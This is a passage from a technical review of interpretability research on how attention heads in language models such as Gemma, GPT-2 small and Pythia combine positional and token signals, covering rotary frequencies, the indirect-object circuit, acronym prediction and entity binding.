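| Follows both equally | 0.89, 0.11 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

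The last head multiplies a token factor by a position factor of the same size, as a head with a distance bias might. Before the swap, the favoured token is at the favoured position. After it, the two advantages cancel out. So two scores near 1 mean uniform attention, but scores of about 0.8 can also come from a head that combines content and position.

The prompts listed 256 sentences such as "Alice likes the color Red" and then asked for one person's colour. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers with eight heads each, early heads tended to have high positional scores and late heads were more symbolic. This order fits induction, which needs a positional head before a symbolic one. Positional and symbolic scores were negatively correlated across heads.

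The balance also depended on which sentence the question was about. Symbolic behaviour predominated for the first sentence, and the balance gradually shifted towards positional behaviour for sentences nearer the end. A head's scores therefore describe how it handles a particular prompt rather than a fixed trait.

The measurement could mislabel late heads as positional because it swaps sentences in the prompt instead of moving a head's input vectors directly, as the definition requires. After a swap, the earlier layers compute new vectors. If those layers write each sentence's index into its vectors, a late head could match that index purely by content, and its attention would stay at the same place.

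### Which frequencies trained heads use

A rotary score is a sum of contributions from pairs of coordinates, each rotating at its own speed, so researchers can study each pair separately. A pair's contribution can't exceed the length of the query's part times the length of the key's part, so Barbero and colleagues measured these lengths in Gemma 7B, averaging over ten Shakespeare quotations.

The slowest pairs were by far the longest in every layer. Fast pairs had noticeable length mainly in the first and last layers. Two of the 16 first-layer heads stood out for their use of fast pairs, and both follow position. A last-layer head that relies mostly on fast pairs also follows position, attending to the current token. The value vectors, which the encoding doesn't rotate, showed no preference for particular coordinates, so the rotation probably causes the pattern.

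Urrutia and colleagues computed positional and symbolic scores for each pair as if it were a separate head. Across Gemma-2-2B, slow pairs were symbolic and moderately fast pairs were positional. The fastest pairs often scored high on both, which implies nearly uniform attention. One head in the middle of the network also scored high on both overall. Most of its length was in the slowest pairs and some was spread over intermediate ones, so it mixed symbolic and positional behaviour.

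The result for the fastest pairs seems to conflict with Gemma 7B, where the sharpest positional heads use these pairs. Very short vectors would explain the uniform attention, since a pair that adds almost nothing to the score can't shift attention toward any token. The block averages may also hide fast rotations. The sentences are about six tokens long, nearly a full turn of the fastest pair, so all blocks have similar averages, and even a head that attends to exactly one token could look uniform.

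Training small models with a fixed frequency gives causal evidence. Urrutia and colleagues trained one-layer models with a single head and a single rotating pair on texts of 32 tokens plus a query. In the index task, the query is a number and the model must name the symbol at that place. In the retrieval task, the query is a symbol and the model must find the number attached to it. Slow rotations were unsuitable for the index task and faster ones for the retrieval task, so the available frequency limits which behaviour a head can learn. (The index task asks for an absolute index, but since all texts have the same length, the model could equally have learned distances from the end.)

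The accuracy of models with the wrong frequency also depended on where the answer was in the text. When the rotation was too slow for the index task, accuracy was lowest in the middle. Slow rotation gives neighbouring places almost the same score, and a place in the middle has neighbours on both sides, while one at the edge has them on only one side. When the rotation was too fast for retrieval, accuracy was highest in the middle, because a query vector can cancel the rotation for only one distance and the middle is the best compromise.

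### Learning to jump by number or by letter

In a follow-up, *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained a separate 12-layer model on each of two tasks that require up to four jumps through a 17-token text. Each layer had only one head, which makes it easier to see what each layer contributes.

In the number task, the text begins with letters and continues with numbers. The model starts at the last token, and each number is how many places to jump back from its own position. The model keeps jumping until it lands on a letter, which is the answer. In the letter task, each token is a pair of characters. The model starts at the last pair and finds the pair whose first letter matches the last pair's second letter. It repeats this until it reaches a pair that contains a number, which is the answer. In "c2 f5 a1 gf hc bg", the pair "bg" leads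 to "gf", which leads to the answer "f5".

The number model needed both kinds of head, while the letter model needed only symbolic ones. The frequencies reflect this difference. In the number model, the average frequency was between 0.87 and 1 radian per token in the first four layers, 0.27 in the fifth and about 0.005 in the last seven. In the letter model, it was 0.087 in the first layer and 0.012 or less in all the others.

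From the attention patterns, Urrutia and colleagues worked out what the heads do. A positional head uses the number at its own place as a distance, looks that far back and copies what it finds only if it is a letter. The text "k m r t 4 2 1" takes two layers:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | k | m | r | t | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| After one layer | k | m | r | t | k | t | 1 |
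| After two layers | k | m | r | t | k | t | t |

In the first layer, the head at place 7 attends to the 2 and copies nothing, while the head at place 6 copies "t", which the second layer can pass on to place 7. The model therefore resolves the chain from its far end, and each extra jump requires another positional head. The later symbolic heads preserve the answer until the output.

In the letter task, the last place copies whatever pair it finds, even if the chain isn't finished. It first replaces "bg" with "gf" and then uses the new pair to find "f5".

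These mechanisms explain the order of learning. The number model learned one jump first, then two, three and four, as more positional heads developed. The letter model learned all four chain lengths at nearly the same time, because they all depend on a symbolic head in the last layer, which developed last. In both models, accuracy peaked only once the heads had become clearly positional or clearly symbolic. At the start of training, every head had high positional and symbolic scores, as expected when random weights produce nearly uniform attention.

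The timing and the attention patterns support this account, but both are observations. Removing individual heads would test more directly whether the model depends on them as described.

### Why each kind fails at the other's task

A purely symbolic head can't perform even one jump by number. For the text "k m r t 2", the answer is "r", and swapping "m" and "r" changes the answer to "m". Like a one-layer model with token-only attention, a symbolic head can't distinguish the two texts, so it gets at least one wrong.

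A purely positional head fails at retrieval for the opposite reason. In "c2 f5 a1 bf", the correct answer is "f5", even if "c2" and "f5" swap places. The head's attention weights depend only on position, so if it attended most to the second position before the swap, it still does afterward and reads "c2" instead.

The second proof assumes that the model outputs the token the head attends to most. Urrutia and colleagues construct an exception, which they describe as rather artificial, in which a feed-forward network computes the answer from the exact mixture of values. Both proofs concern a single layer, so deeper models can still solve the tasks by combining heads.

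### How the winning margin shrinks in longer texts

A head reliably picks out the right token only if that token's score is clearly above the runner-up's. Urrutia and colleagues call the gap between the two scores the discrepancy and derive bounds on it for two hand-built heads, each with a single rotating pair and vectors of length 1.

For the jump by number, all keys are identical and the query encodes the required distance $\sigma$. A token at distance $d$ then scores $\cos((d-\sigma)\theta)$, which peaks at the right place. The gap at text length $n$ satisfies

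$$\Delta_{\text{index}}(n) \le \min\Big\{1-\cos\theta,\ \frac{2\pi^2}{n^2}\Big\}$$

The first limit comes from the neighbouring token, which is only one step of rotation away. The second arises because some of the angles for different distances must lie close together on the circle. If the circle is divided into $n$ equal sectors, at least two of the $n+1$ angles $0,\theta,2\theta,\dots,n\theta$ must fall into the same sector. Some distance of at most $n$ tokens therefore rotates the pair to within $2\pi/n$ of a full turn, and a token that far from the right one scores almost as high. This second limit applies only to texts that contain a token at that distance.

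For retrieval, the head places the letters at equal steps around a circle. With eight letters, the step is $\omega = 2\pi/8$. Rotation by distance can make a wrong letter look more like the right one, which gives

$$\Delta_{\text{retrieval}}(n) \le 1-\cos(\omega - n\theta)$$

Urrutia and colleagues insert a frequency of 0.8 radians per token from the second layer of the number model and one of 0.0027 radians per token from the third layer of the letter model. The table also shows the factor, $\ln 2/\Delta$, by which a head would have to multiply its scores to give the right token twice the weight of the runner-up if the gap were as large as the bound allows.

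| Text length | Gap for number jumps, at most | Magnification needed | Gap for retrieval, at most | Magnification needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.077 | 9 | 0.26 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 350 | 0.13 | 5.3 |

The gap for number jumps falls with the square of the length, whereas the gap for retrieval depends on how slowly the pair rotates. If the pair didn't rotate, the retrieval gap wouldn't shrink.

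The bounds describe the hand-built heads better than the trained ones. At 0.8 radians per token, the near-tie at eight tokens in the earlier rotary example reduces the actual gap at length 16 to about 0.007, far below the bound. The trained head has 64 pairs, so it can avoid such near-ties. The retrieval bound, which is derived for much shorter texts, reaches zero near length 291, yet the trained letter model worked well far beyond that length. The bounds predict which task should get worse faster as texts grow longer, but not the length at which a trained model fails.

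### Longer texts in small and large models

To test the prediction, Urrutia and colleagues lengthened the texts by adding unneeded tokens at the beginning. The letter model stayed above 90% accuracy up to length 850, which they report as 53 times the training length. The number model could handle almost no added length, even though the jumps were no longer than before.

They then gave one-jump versions of both tasks to commercial language models. The prompts explained the rules, included worked examples and required a single token as the answer. The models had to reply without reasoning, meaning that they couldn't write out intermediate steps first. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over five sets of problems:

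| Text length | GPT-5.4, numbers | GPT-5.4, letters | GPT-5.5, numbers | GPT-5.5, letters | Claude Sonnet 3.7, numbers | Claude Sonnet 3.7, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 32 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| 300 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

At length 32 and beyond, all three models did much better with letters than with numbers. The evidence of a length effect is clearest for GPT-5.4, which handled both tasks almost perfectly at length 12 but by length 32 could do only the letter task well. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 already had trouble with numbers at length 12. Letter accuracy also fell in the longest texts, to 0.40 for GPT-5.4.

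The choice of models favours the letter task. To be included, a model had to get at least 85% of letter problems right at length 16, but there was no such requirement for numbers. This excluded Qwen 3.6 Plus, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek v4 Pro. Newer Claude models, including Opus 4.6 and 4.7, were also excluded because they wrote out their reasoning on longer texts instead of giving a single token.

The results also don't show why the commercial models fail. Their developers don't publish enough detail to tell whether the rotary bounds apply to them. If the required jumps ranged over the whole text, they also got longer as the text grew, unlike those in the small model. A model that reasons in writing could avoid the long jump by numbering the tokens one by one. The figures apply only to the models tested, answering immediately, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer ones.

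### Heads that need both place and symbol

Some tasks require a head to match a symbol and then choose among the matches by position. Urrutia and colleagues (2025) study a version of the retrieval task in which the queried symbol occurs at least twice and the answer depends on the most recent occurrence. A purely symbolic head scores all the copies equally, and a purely positional head can't find them when their positions change.

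One head can solve the task with two pairs of coordinates, one that doesn't rotate and one that turns slowly. If $u_j$ and $u_n$ are the directions that stand for the symbol at place $j$ and the queried symbol, the score is

$$s_{nj} = u_j\cdot u_n + \cos\big((n-j)\,\theta\big)$$

The first term is highest for copies of the symbol, and the second is higher for the nearer copy. The distance penalty from the second term must stay small, or a recent wrong symbol could outscore an older right one. With 16 symbols spread evenly around a circle, a symbol adjacent to the right one on the circle scores 0.076 lower on the first term. The distance penalty has to stay below that over the whole text, so for 33 tokens $\theta$ can be at most about 0.012 radians per token. Two copies at distances of 10 and 11 then differ in score by only about 0.0015. In training, models with a single rotating pair failed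 at this task, while models with an additional unrotated pair solved it as long as the rotating pair didn't turn too fast.

Bracket matching is harder, because the nearest opening bracket may already be closed. After "( [", the next closing bracket must be "]", but after "( [ ]" it must be ")". A head that combined bracket identity with a preference for recent tokens would attend to "[" in both cases. The model also has to track which brackets are still open.

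In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied how Pythia-1B, an open model with 16 layers of eight heads each, predicts closing brackets. They counted an answer as correct only if the right closing bracket was the model's most probable next token. With four types of bracket, final accuracy was 59.5%. Most errors were opening brackets, which are often legal too. Among the four closing brackets alone, the model ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

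Roles were assigned to 26 components using ablation, probes and patching. Feed-forward networks and three heads in the early layers update a record of the open brackets. Five heads in later layers (three in the eighth, one in the tenth and one in the fifteenth) then read from this record which type of bracket has to close next. Removing the directions that hold the record from the output of the components that write it lowered accuracy on held-out texts from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%, so the model uses the record.

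In this circuit, early components turn the order of the brackets into content that later heads can read. Those heads could follow symbols and still depend on word order, as induction heads do. Ji and colleagues identified the circuit in one model, using artificial strings of brackets. Their tests establish what the five heads read, but not how much of the heads' attention comes from place and how much from symbol.

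## Token and position signals in the indirect-object circuit

GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) identifies the attention heads that produce this answer. The paper calls the task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". A simple way to solve it is to find all the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

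The rule depends only on token identity, but heads in GPT-2 small pass on both the repeated name and the position where it first occurred. The position affects the answer more than the name does.

Wang and colleagues built their test sentences from 15 templates in which either name can come first. Across 100,000 sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference was 3.56, so the right name was typically about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

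### The heads and what they pass on

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes. (The abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* on the conference website gives the number as 28, but the heads described in the paper add up to 26.) The table lists the classes roughly in the order they act on the example sentence.

| Class | Heads | Attends from | Attends to | Effect |
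|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | "went" | first "John" | record at "went" that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | record that "John" is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction heads | 4 | second "John" | "went" | record the same information by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | final "to" | second "John" | turn the name movers away from the first "John" |
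| Name movers | 3 | final "to" | "Mary" | raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | 2 | final "to" | "Mary" | lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | 8 | final "to" | mostly one or both names | copy "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues found the heads with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one head sends to chosen later components while the other heads keep their original outputs. The replacement activations came from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". Because no name repeats in these sentences, patching a head that matters for the task should lower the logit difference.

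Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. They found three heads in the tenth and eleventh layers that directly raised the logit of the correct name. These heads, called name movers, put an average of 0.59 of their attention on that name, and they copy whichever name they attend to. When the researchers simulated full attention to a name, it was among the five tokens the head promoted most in over 95% of cases for name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

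The S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries so that the name movers attend to Mary more than John. When Wang and colleagues patched all four S-inhibition heads at once, the name movers attended less to Mary and more to the first John.

The induction heads would usually promote "went", but in this circuit the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as a sign that "John" has already occurred and where it occurred.

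Surprisingly, removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads that had contributed little before took over the copying. The model kept 87% of its logit difference when every head outside the circuit was replaced by its average output.

### Separating the two signals

Wang and colleagues distinguish two signals that the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers. The token signal reduces the name movers' attention to copies of "John", while the position signal reduces their attention to the position of the first "John", whichever name is there. Both signals favour "Mary" in an ordinary sentence, so researchers have to alter the sentence to separate their effects.

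The test runs the model on an altered sentence, takes the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads and inserts them into a run on the original sentence. Three alterations give different combinations of signals:

- Random names in the same places keep the position signal, but the token signal now refers to a name that isn't in the original sentence.
- Swapping the two names in the first clause keeps the token signal and inverts the position signal.
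- Swapping the roles, so that Mary gives the drink, inverts both signals.

Combining these alterations gives six conditions, counting the unaltered sentence. In the table, short patterns stand for the sentences that supplied the S-inhibition outputs. The original sentence always has the pattern "Mary and John …, John". A positive number means the model ranks Mary above John.

| Source of the signals | Name to avoid | Place to avoid | Measured logit difference | Fitted value |
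|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John …, John | John | John's | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Anna and Paul …, Paul | neither | John's | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| John and Mary …, Mary | Mary | John's | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| John and Mary …, John | John | Mary's | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| Paul and Anna …, Paul | neither | Mary's | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| Mary and John …, Mary | Mary | Mary's | −3.16 | −3.30 |

In the fourth row, the source sentence is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The repeated name is John, and it first occurs before Mary. The token signal is therefore still correct for the original sentence, but the position signal points to the place where Mary stands in the original. The two signals conflict, and the position signal has the larger effect. The logit difference of −0.99 means that the model typically gives John about 2.7 times the probability of Mary.

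The fitted values come from a simple equation. Let $S_{\text{pos}}$ be 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one. Let $S_{\text{tok}}$ be 1 for the original token signal, 0 for a random name and −1 for the inverted signal. Then

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

For the fourth row, this gives $-2.31 + 0.99 = -1.32$. Position accounts for $2.31/(2.31+0.99)$, or 70%, of the fitted effect. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, repeats these coefficients and cites the paper's 2023 version.

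The way queries work explains why the two effects roughly add up. Suppose the token signal subtracts $\tau$ from a name mover's score for any copy of the named token, and the position signal subtracts $\rho$ from its score for whatever stands at the signalled place. The score of Mary minus the score of the first John then changes by

$$\rho\,S_{\text{pos}} + \tau\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

This sum has the same form as the fit. The softmax and later layers could distort it, but the measured effects are close to additive. Inverting the position signal lowers the logit difference by similar amounts whether the token signal is original (4.54), random (4.41) or inverted (4.93).

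Wang and colleagues report an average error of 7% of the baseline. Every measured value is 0.14 to 0.45 above its fitted value, so adding a constant of 0.28 would reduce the average error from about 0.28 to 0.10 without changing either coefficient. The model therefore seems to have a small bias toward Mary that doesn't depend on either signal.

The experiment has no condition with a neutral position signal. Extrapolating from the equation suggests that the token signal alone would give a logit difference of about 1, which would still favour Mary. The 70% also depends on how strongly each alteration changes its signal, so it describes the balance between position and token identity only for this model on these sentences.

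### Where the position signal comes from

The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second John, so they can't read the first John's position directly. An earlier head has to move that information to the second John. The duplicate-token and induction heads are the obvious candidates, since where they attend depends on the first John's position.

Wang and colleagues tested this by patching the outputs of both groups. Outputs from sentences with a different position signal caused at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that patching the S-inhibition heads caused. Outputs from sentences that repeated a different name in the same places caused less than 8% of that drop.

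The position signal therefore comes mostly from these two groups, while the token signal does not seem to depend on them. The token signal likely comes from the second "John" itself, whose residual stream already contains the token's identity, which an S-inhibition head can copy directly. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes the duplicate-token heads as passing on both the position and the identity of the repeated name. They may pass on both, but the patching result suggests that the model makes little use of the identity.

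### Distance, order or a neighbouring word

Swapping Mary and John in the first clause changes several things at once. The first John's absolute index goes from 4 to 2, and its distance from the second John increases from 6 tokens to 8. It also becomes the first name instead of the second and no longer follows "and". The swap test can't show which of these changes inverts the position signal.

A further test rules out the absolute index. Wang and colleagues patched in S-inhibition outputs from sentences with a longer opening, which shifts every index but keeps the distance between the two Johns the same. The logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57. They expect that most of the signal encodes how far back the first John is from the second.

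The result fits the other two possibilities equally well, because a longer opening doesn't change the order of the names or the word before John. A distance would also be awkward for the name movers to use, because they attend from the end of the sentence. They would have to combine the distance between the two Johns with the distance from the second John to the end, which differs between templates.

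*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes the dominant signal in terms of order, as avoiding either the first or the second name. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) supports a description based on the neighbouring word. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks an activation into a few active features, which researchers can try to interpret. One such feature in GPT-2 small marks a repeated name whose earlier copy followed "and". When the repeated name is second in the first clause, the S-inhibition heads turn this feature into a signal against attending to the name after "and". When the names are in the other order, the heads partly do the opposite and raise attention to the name that should be the answer.

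If the signal works this way, the name movers find a position by what its vector contains. The vector at "John" can contain a record of the preceding "and", just as the vector at "went" contains a record of "John". Attention to the preceding token would supply the order information, and later heads could match it like any other symbol. All 15 templates join the two names with "and", so results on the original sentences cannot distinguish this account from one based on order.

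### One direction that selects a name

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found directions in the residual stream that carry the signals. They started from the model's weights. For each head, a matrix $W_{OV}$ describes how the vector it reads determines what it writes. In GPT-2 small, this matrix is a sum of 64 simpler ones:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_{r=1}^{64} g_r\,u_r v_r^\top$$

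Each piece reads the input along one direction, $u_r$, and writes along another, $v_r$, with strength $g_r$. To measure how well a piece $W_1$ feeds a later head's matrix $W_2$, they calculated

$$C(W_1,W_2) = \frac{\lVert W_1W_2\rVert}{\lVert W_1\rVert\,\lVert W_2\rVert}$$

where the bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is high if the first matrix writes into directions that the second reads. For whole heads, it was too noisy to identify the known connections. For single pieces, it showed that each S-inhibition head has one piece that feeds a name mover much more strongly than the rest do. In one head, this piece scored five standard deviations above the average.

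Merullo and colleagues then edited the weights and measured the name mover's attention to Mary minus its attention to the first John. This difference was about 0.7 in the unedited model. It fell to about 0.3 when they kept only the best-matching piece of each S-inhibition head, and to 0.04 when they instead kept the piece with the greatest strength $g_r$. A piece's match with the name mover therefore mattered more than its strength.

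A replacement test gives the clearest evidence that the signal can work without token identity. Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of one S-inhibition head with a multiple of its direction $v_r$. The multiple determined whether the name mover avoided the first or the second name, regardless of which name was repeated. The inserted vector came from the weights and contained nothing about the sentence, so it couldn't have carried the name "John". In a similar test on a duplicate-token head, two directions together controlled which name the name mover avoided. Random heads had no such effect.

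A fixed vector that selects the first or second name in many sentences is better explained as a signal of order than of exact distance, because the exact distance would change with the template. The vector could still represent a rough distance, or whether a name follows "and".

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* warns that when patching a few directions changes a model's output, the change may not come from the mechanism it appears to reveal. As a check, Merullo and colleagues swapped the activations along three S-inhibition directions between pairs of nearly identical sentences. This removed 97.5% of the average preference for the right name, but the model switched to the other name in only 35% of cases.

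### Longer lists and repeated names

The same heads help GPT-2 small find a missing item in a list. Merullo and colleagues gave it prompts that mention 3 to 20 objects to buy and then repeat all but one in a different order, so the missing object should come next. The S-inhibition heads attended to the repeated objects and lowered the name mover's attention to them.

With three or more objects, changing one S-inhibition direction could generally move the name mover's attention only to the first or last object. Changing three directions together could also move it to the objects in between. Each object had its own region in this three-dimensional space, determined by its position in the list rather than its identity. The regions became small and started to break up at around nine or ten objects.

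Setting the three directions to the region for the correct place raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly the same as the unaltered model with four. This shows that the model often fails to use a place signal that its later heads could follow. The intervention is not a practical way to improve the model, because it requires knowing the place of the right answer.

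*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) examines a task without a repeated token, in which the model answers questions about the colour of an object in a list. The inhibition heads are active in this task too, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of concentrating it on the wrong ones, so the signal is too noisy to help. The paper suggests that the heads lack their usual cue because none of the colours has occurred twice.

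The circuit also has trouble when both names repeat. Wang and colleagues repeated Mary's name by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses. As a control, they inserted a sentence about John instead.

| Sentences | Logit difference | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| John mentioned once more | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Mary mentioned once more | 1.23 | 23.4% |

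The model wrongly ranked John above Mary far more often when Mary also occurred twice, as expected if it relies on detecting repeats. But it still ranked Mary higher in more than three quarters of cases, even though dropping every repeated name would leave nothing to output. The S-inhibition heads attended to both the second Mary and the second John in these sentences, and Wang and colleagues didn't work out how the model still ranked Mary higher.

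### Gaps in the account

The experiments show that a position signal exists and which heads supply it, but not how those heads compute it. Wang and colleagues didn't check whether the duplicate-token heads copy information from the position vectors, or how the induction heads turn their attention into a pointer. Nanda's *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild* lists open questions from Variengien, one of the circuit's discoverers, including how the signal represents position and how a duplicate-token head's weights detect a repeat.

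The role of the feed-forward networks is also unclear. The model still performed the task well after the removal of any one of them except the first, but removing all of them after the first made it unable to do the task. The 87% figure comes from a test that left these networks in place, so attention heads alone may not explain the behaviour.

The circuit is incomplete even as an account of the attention heads. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. The results were similar for most sets of heads, but when the researchers searched for sets that would make them differ, they found some for which the logit differences were up to 3.09 apart, so the full model evidently has other ways of doing the task.

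Variengien later applied a stricter test that preserved only direct interactions between heads in the circuit and certain broader inputs to those heads. The logit difference fell to 0.83, or 22% of the original, with a spread of ±64 percentage points. Variengien's best guess was that the circuit is among the best small sets of connections for describing this behaviour, but that many other connections matter too.

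### Detecting a repeat before learning to avoid it

Early in training, models start to predict the repeated name more often than the correct one, so their accuracy on the indirect-object task falls below the 50% expected by chance before it recovers. *Detection Without Suppression* reports this dip in 15 training runs from two model families.

For Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million parameters, accuracy during the dip was 41%. Yet a linear probe on the vector at the second John classified the name as repeated or new with 99% accuracy. A probe on the untrained model already reached about 89%, so the model therefore had the information from the start but could not use it for the task.

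*Detection Without Suppression* used patching to replace the second John with a name that isn't a repeat. During the dip, this raised the logit difference by 0.94, so the repeat had been pushing the model towards the wrong answer. After the recovery, the same replacement lowered it by 4.13, because the model now relied on the repeat to find the right answer. Patching another position had no effect.

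Simple copying would explain the initial mistake. A head that attends to all names equally and copies them gives John twice as much weight as Mary, because John occurs twice. The bag-of-tokens formula at the start gives the same result for token-only attention with equal scores. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) documents the dip in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and also links it to copying that develops before suppression.

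The S-inhibition heads, which later contribute 10.8 times as much to the logit difference as the name movers, had little measurable effect during the dip. Merullo and colleagues found that the main inhibition head in the same 160-million-parameter model sends its signal mostly through one piece of its weight matrix, as in GPT-2 small. Adding that piece from the finished model to earlier versions made them better at avoiding the repeated name. Later parts of the network could apparently respond to the signal before the model had learned to send it strongly.

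### Acronyms and position from the causal mask

When GPT-2 small predicts acronyms, it appears to get position from the causal mask rather than directly from its position vectors. In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) gave the model prompts such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (", which it should continue with "WVZ", one letter at a time. They used 800 unusual three-word names so that the model could not have memorised the answers.

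A circuit of eight heads performed the task slightly better than the full model. Five of the eight, including one name mover and both previous-token heads, also belong to the indirect-object circuit. Four of the eight are letter movers, which attend to the first letter of the correct word and copy it without the space before it.

For the second and third letters, the letter movers can use the previous letter as a cue. For example, after "W", the model needs the initial of the word that follows "Wreck". The first letter has no such cue, so the heads have to find the first word by its position. Because every prompt has the same layout, this position can mean either an absolute index or the first of three words.

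When García-Carrasco and colleagues swapped the position vectors of the first and third initials, the attention of the most important letter mover barely changed. They then tested whether the heads use each token's attention to the start-of-text marker. This attention generally falls as attention is spread over more tokens, like the $1/t$ signal in the counting construction.

To test this, they swapped only these attention values between the first and third initials. This shifted the letter mover's attention much more, especially for the first letter of the acronym. On average, swapping the position vectors as well made the model predict the third word's initial instead of the first word's. Swaps between neighbouring words had little effect, perhaps because their attention to the start marker differs less.

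The experiment gives good evidence that GPT-2 small uses attention to the start marker as a position signal here, but weaker evidence that the position vectors don't matter. The first and third initials are only four tokens apart, and nearby position vectors in GPT-2 are usually similar because they lie close together on the helix. Swapping them may therefore change little even if a head uses them. The start-marker swap is a stronger test because, under uniform attention, the marker's share of attention falls from 1/3 at the first initial to 1/7 at the third.

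## How models use list position to remember which items belong together

Suppose a model reads "Ann has the tea, Joe has the jam, Pete has the pie. Who has the jam?" To answer, it has to connect "jam" with "Joe", which researchers call binding. Matching tokens can locate the earlier "jam" but can't identify who has it. If Ann and Joe swapped items, the text would contain the same tokens, but the answer would be Ann. An induction head doesn't help either, because it would copy the token after the earlier "jam", which is a comma.

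A model can solve the problem by numbering the groups by position, meaning their order in the list. "Jam" is in the second group, so the answer is the person in that group.

### Binding identifiers, ordering identifiers and lookbacks

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model gives both members of a pair the same abstract label, a binding identifier. Their texts stated that one person lives in the capital of France, for instance, and another in the capital of Thailand, and then asked for one person's city. They assumed that the vector at each item is a sum:

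$$\text{vector at the item} = f(\text{item}) + b(k)$$

Here $k$ is the number of the pair, and people and countries each have their own set of vectors $b(k)$. To test this, the researchers estimated the difference $b(1)-b(0)$ for countries from 500 samples, then added it to the first country's vector and subtracted it from the second's, which should exchange the labels.

In a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, exchanging the cities' labels reduced accuracy from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model gave each person the other's city. Exchanging the people's labels had the same effect, and exchanging both sets restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length changed almost nothing. Labels taken from a task about coloured shapes also worked on a three-person version of the city task, with 71% accuracy compared with 33% by chance.

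Feng and Steinhardt also swapped the rotary positions of the two people's vectors. The answers hardly changed, so the model doesn't look up the answer by token index. But the model had already computed the vectors before the swap, so order could still have determined the labels.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that the labels do follow order. They used lists of seven boxes and their contents, with entries such as "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M". In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the vectors of the boxes lay along one direction in list order. They call a box's place along this direction its ordering identifier.

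They then moved the vector of "Z" in the question along that direction in equal steps. One step changed the model's answer from "coffee" to "stone", and two steps changed it to "map", the third item. Three steps gave "map" again, and four gave "string", the fifth item, so a step doesn't always move the answer exactly one place down the list.

Adding filler words at the front changed the token indices but barely moved the boxes along the direction. The direction therefore encodes ordinal place. It was nearly as clear in texts that mentioned boxes and objects without saying that any object was in a box, so it seems to record order even when there is nothing to bind.

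The model still has to use these labels to find the answer. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) describes this process as a lookback, a term it attributes to Prakash and colleagues (2025). The items in the list carry binding information that serves as an address. The question produces a matching pointer at the last token, and attention uses the pointer to find and copy the item at that address.

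Gur-Arieh and colleagues traced the pointer in Gemma 2 2B by blocking attention in layers 11 to 16. When the last token couldn't attend to the item named in the question, accuracy fell from 98% to 37%. When it also couldn't attend to the token after that item, accuracy fell to 8%. The pointer therefore reaches the last token mainly through the item named in the question.

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) also found that models look up bindings again when needed. In Qwen and Pythia models, a probe at an object's token could identify that object's colours only slightly better than those of a competing object. This small advantage disappeared within about 16 sentences of filler.

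### Three ways to find the answer

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe three retrieval mechanisms as causal models, which are small programs with one stored variable that determines the output. For the opening example and the question "What does Joe have?", the mechanisms work like this:

| Mechanism | Stored variable | How it finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | second group | take the object in the second group |
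| Lexical | "Joe" | take the object in the group that contains "Joe" |
| Reflexive | pointer to "jam" | find "jam" in the text and output it |

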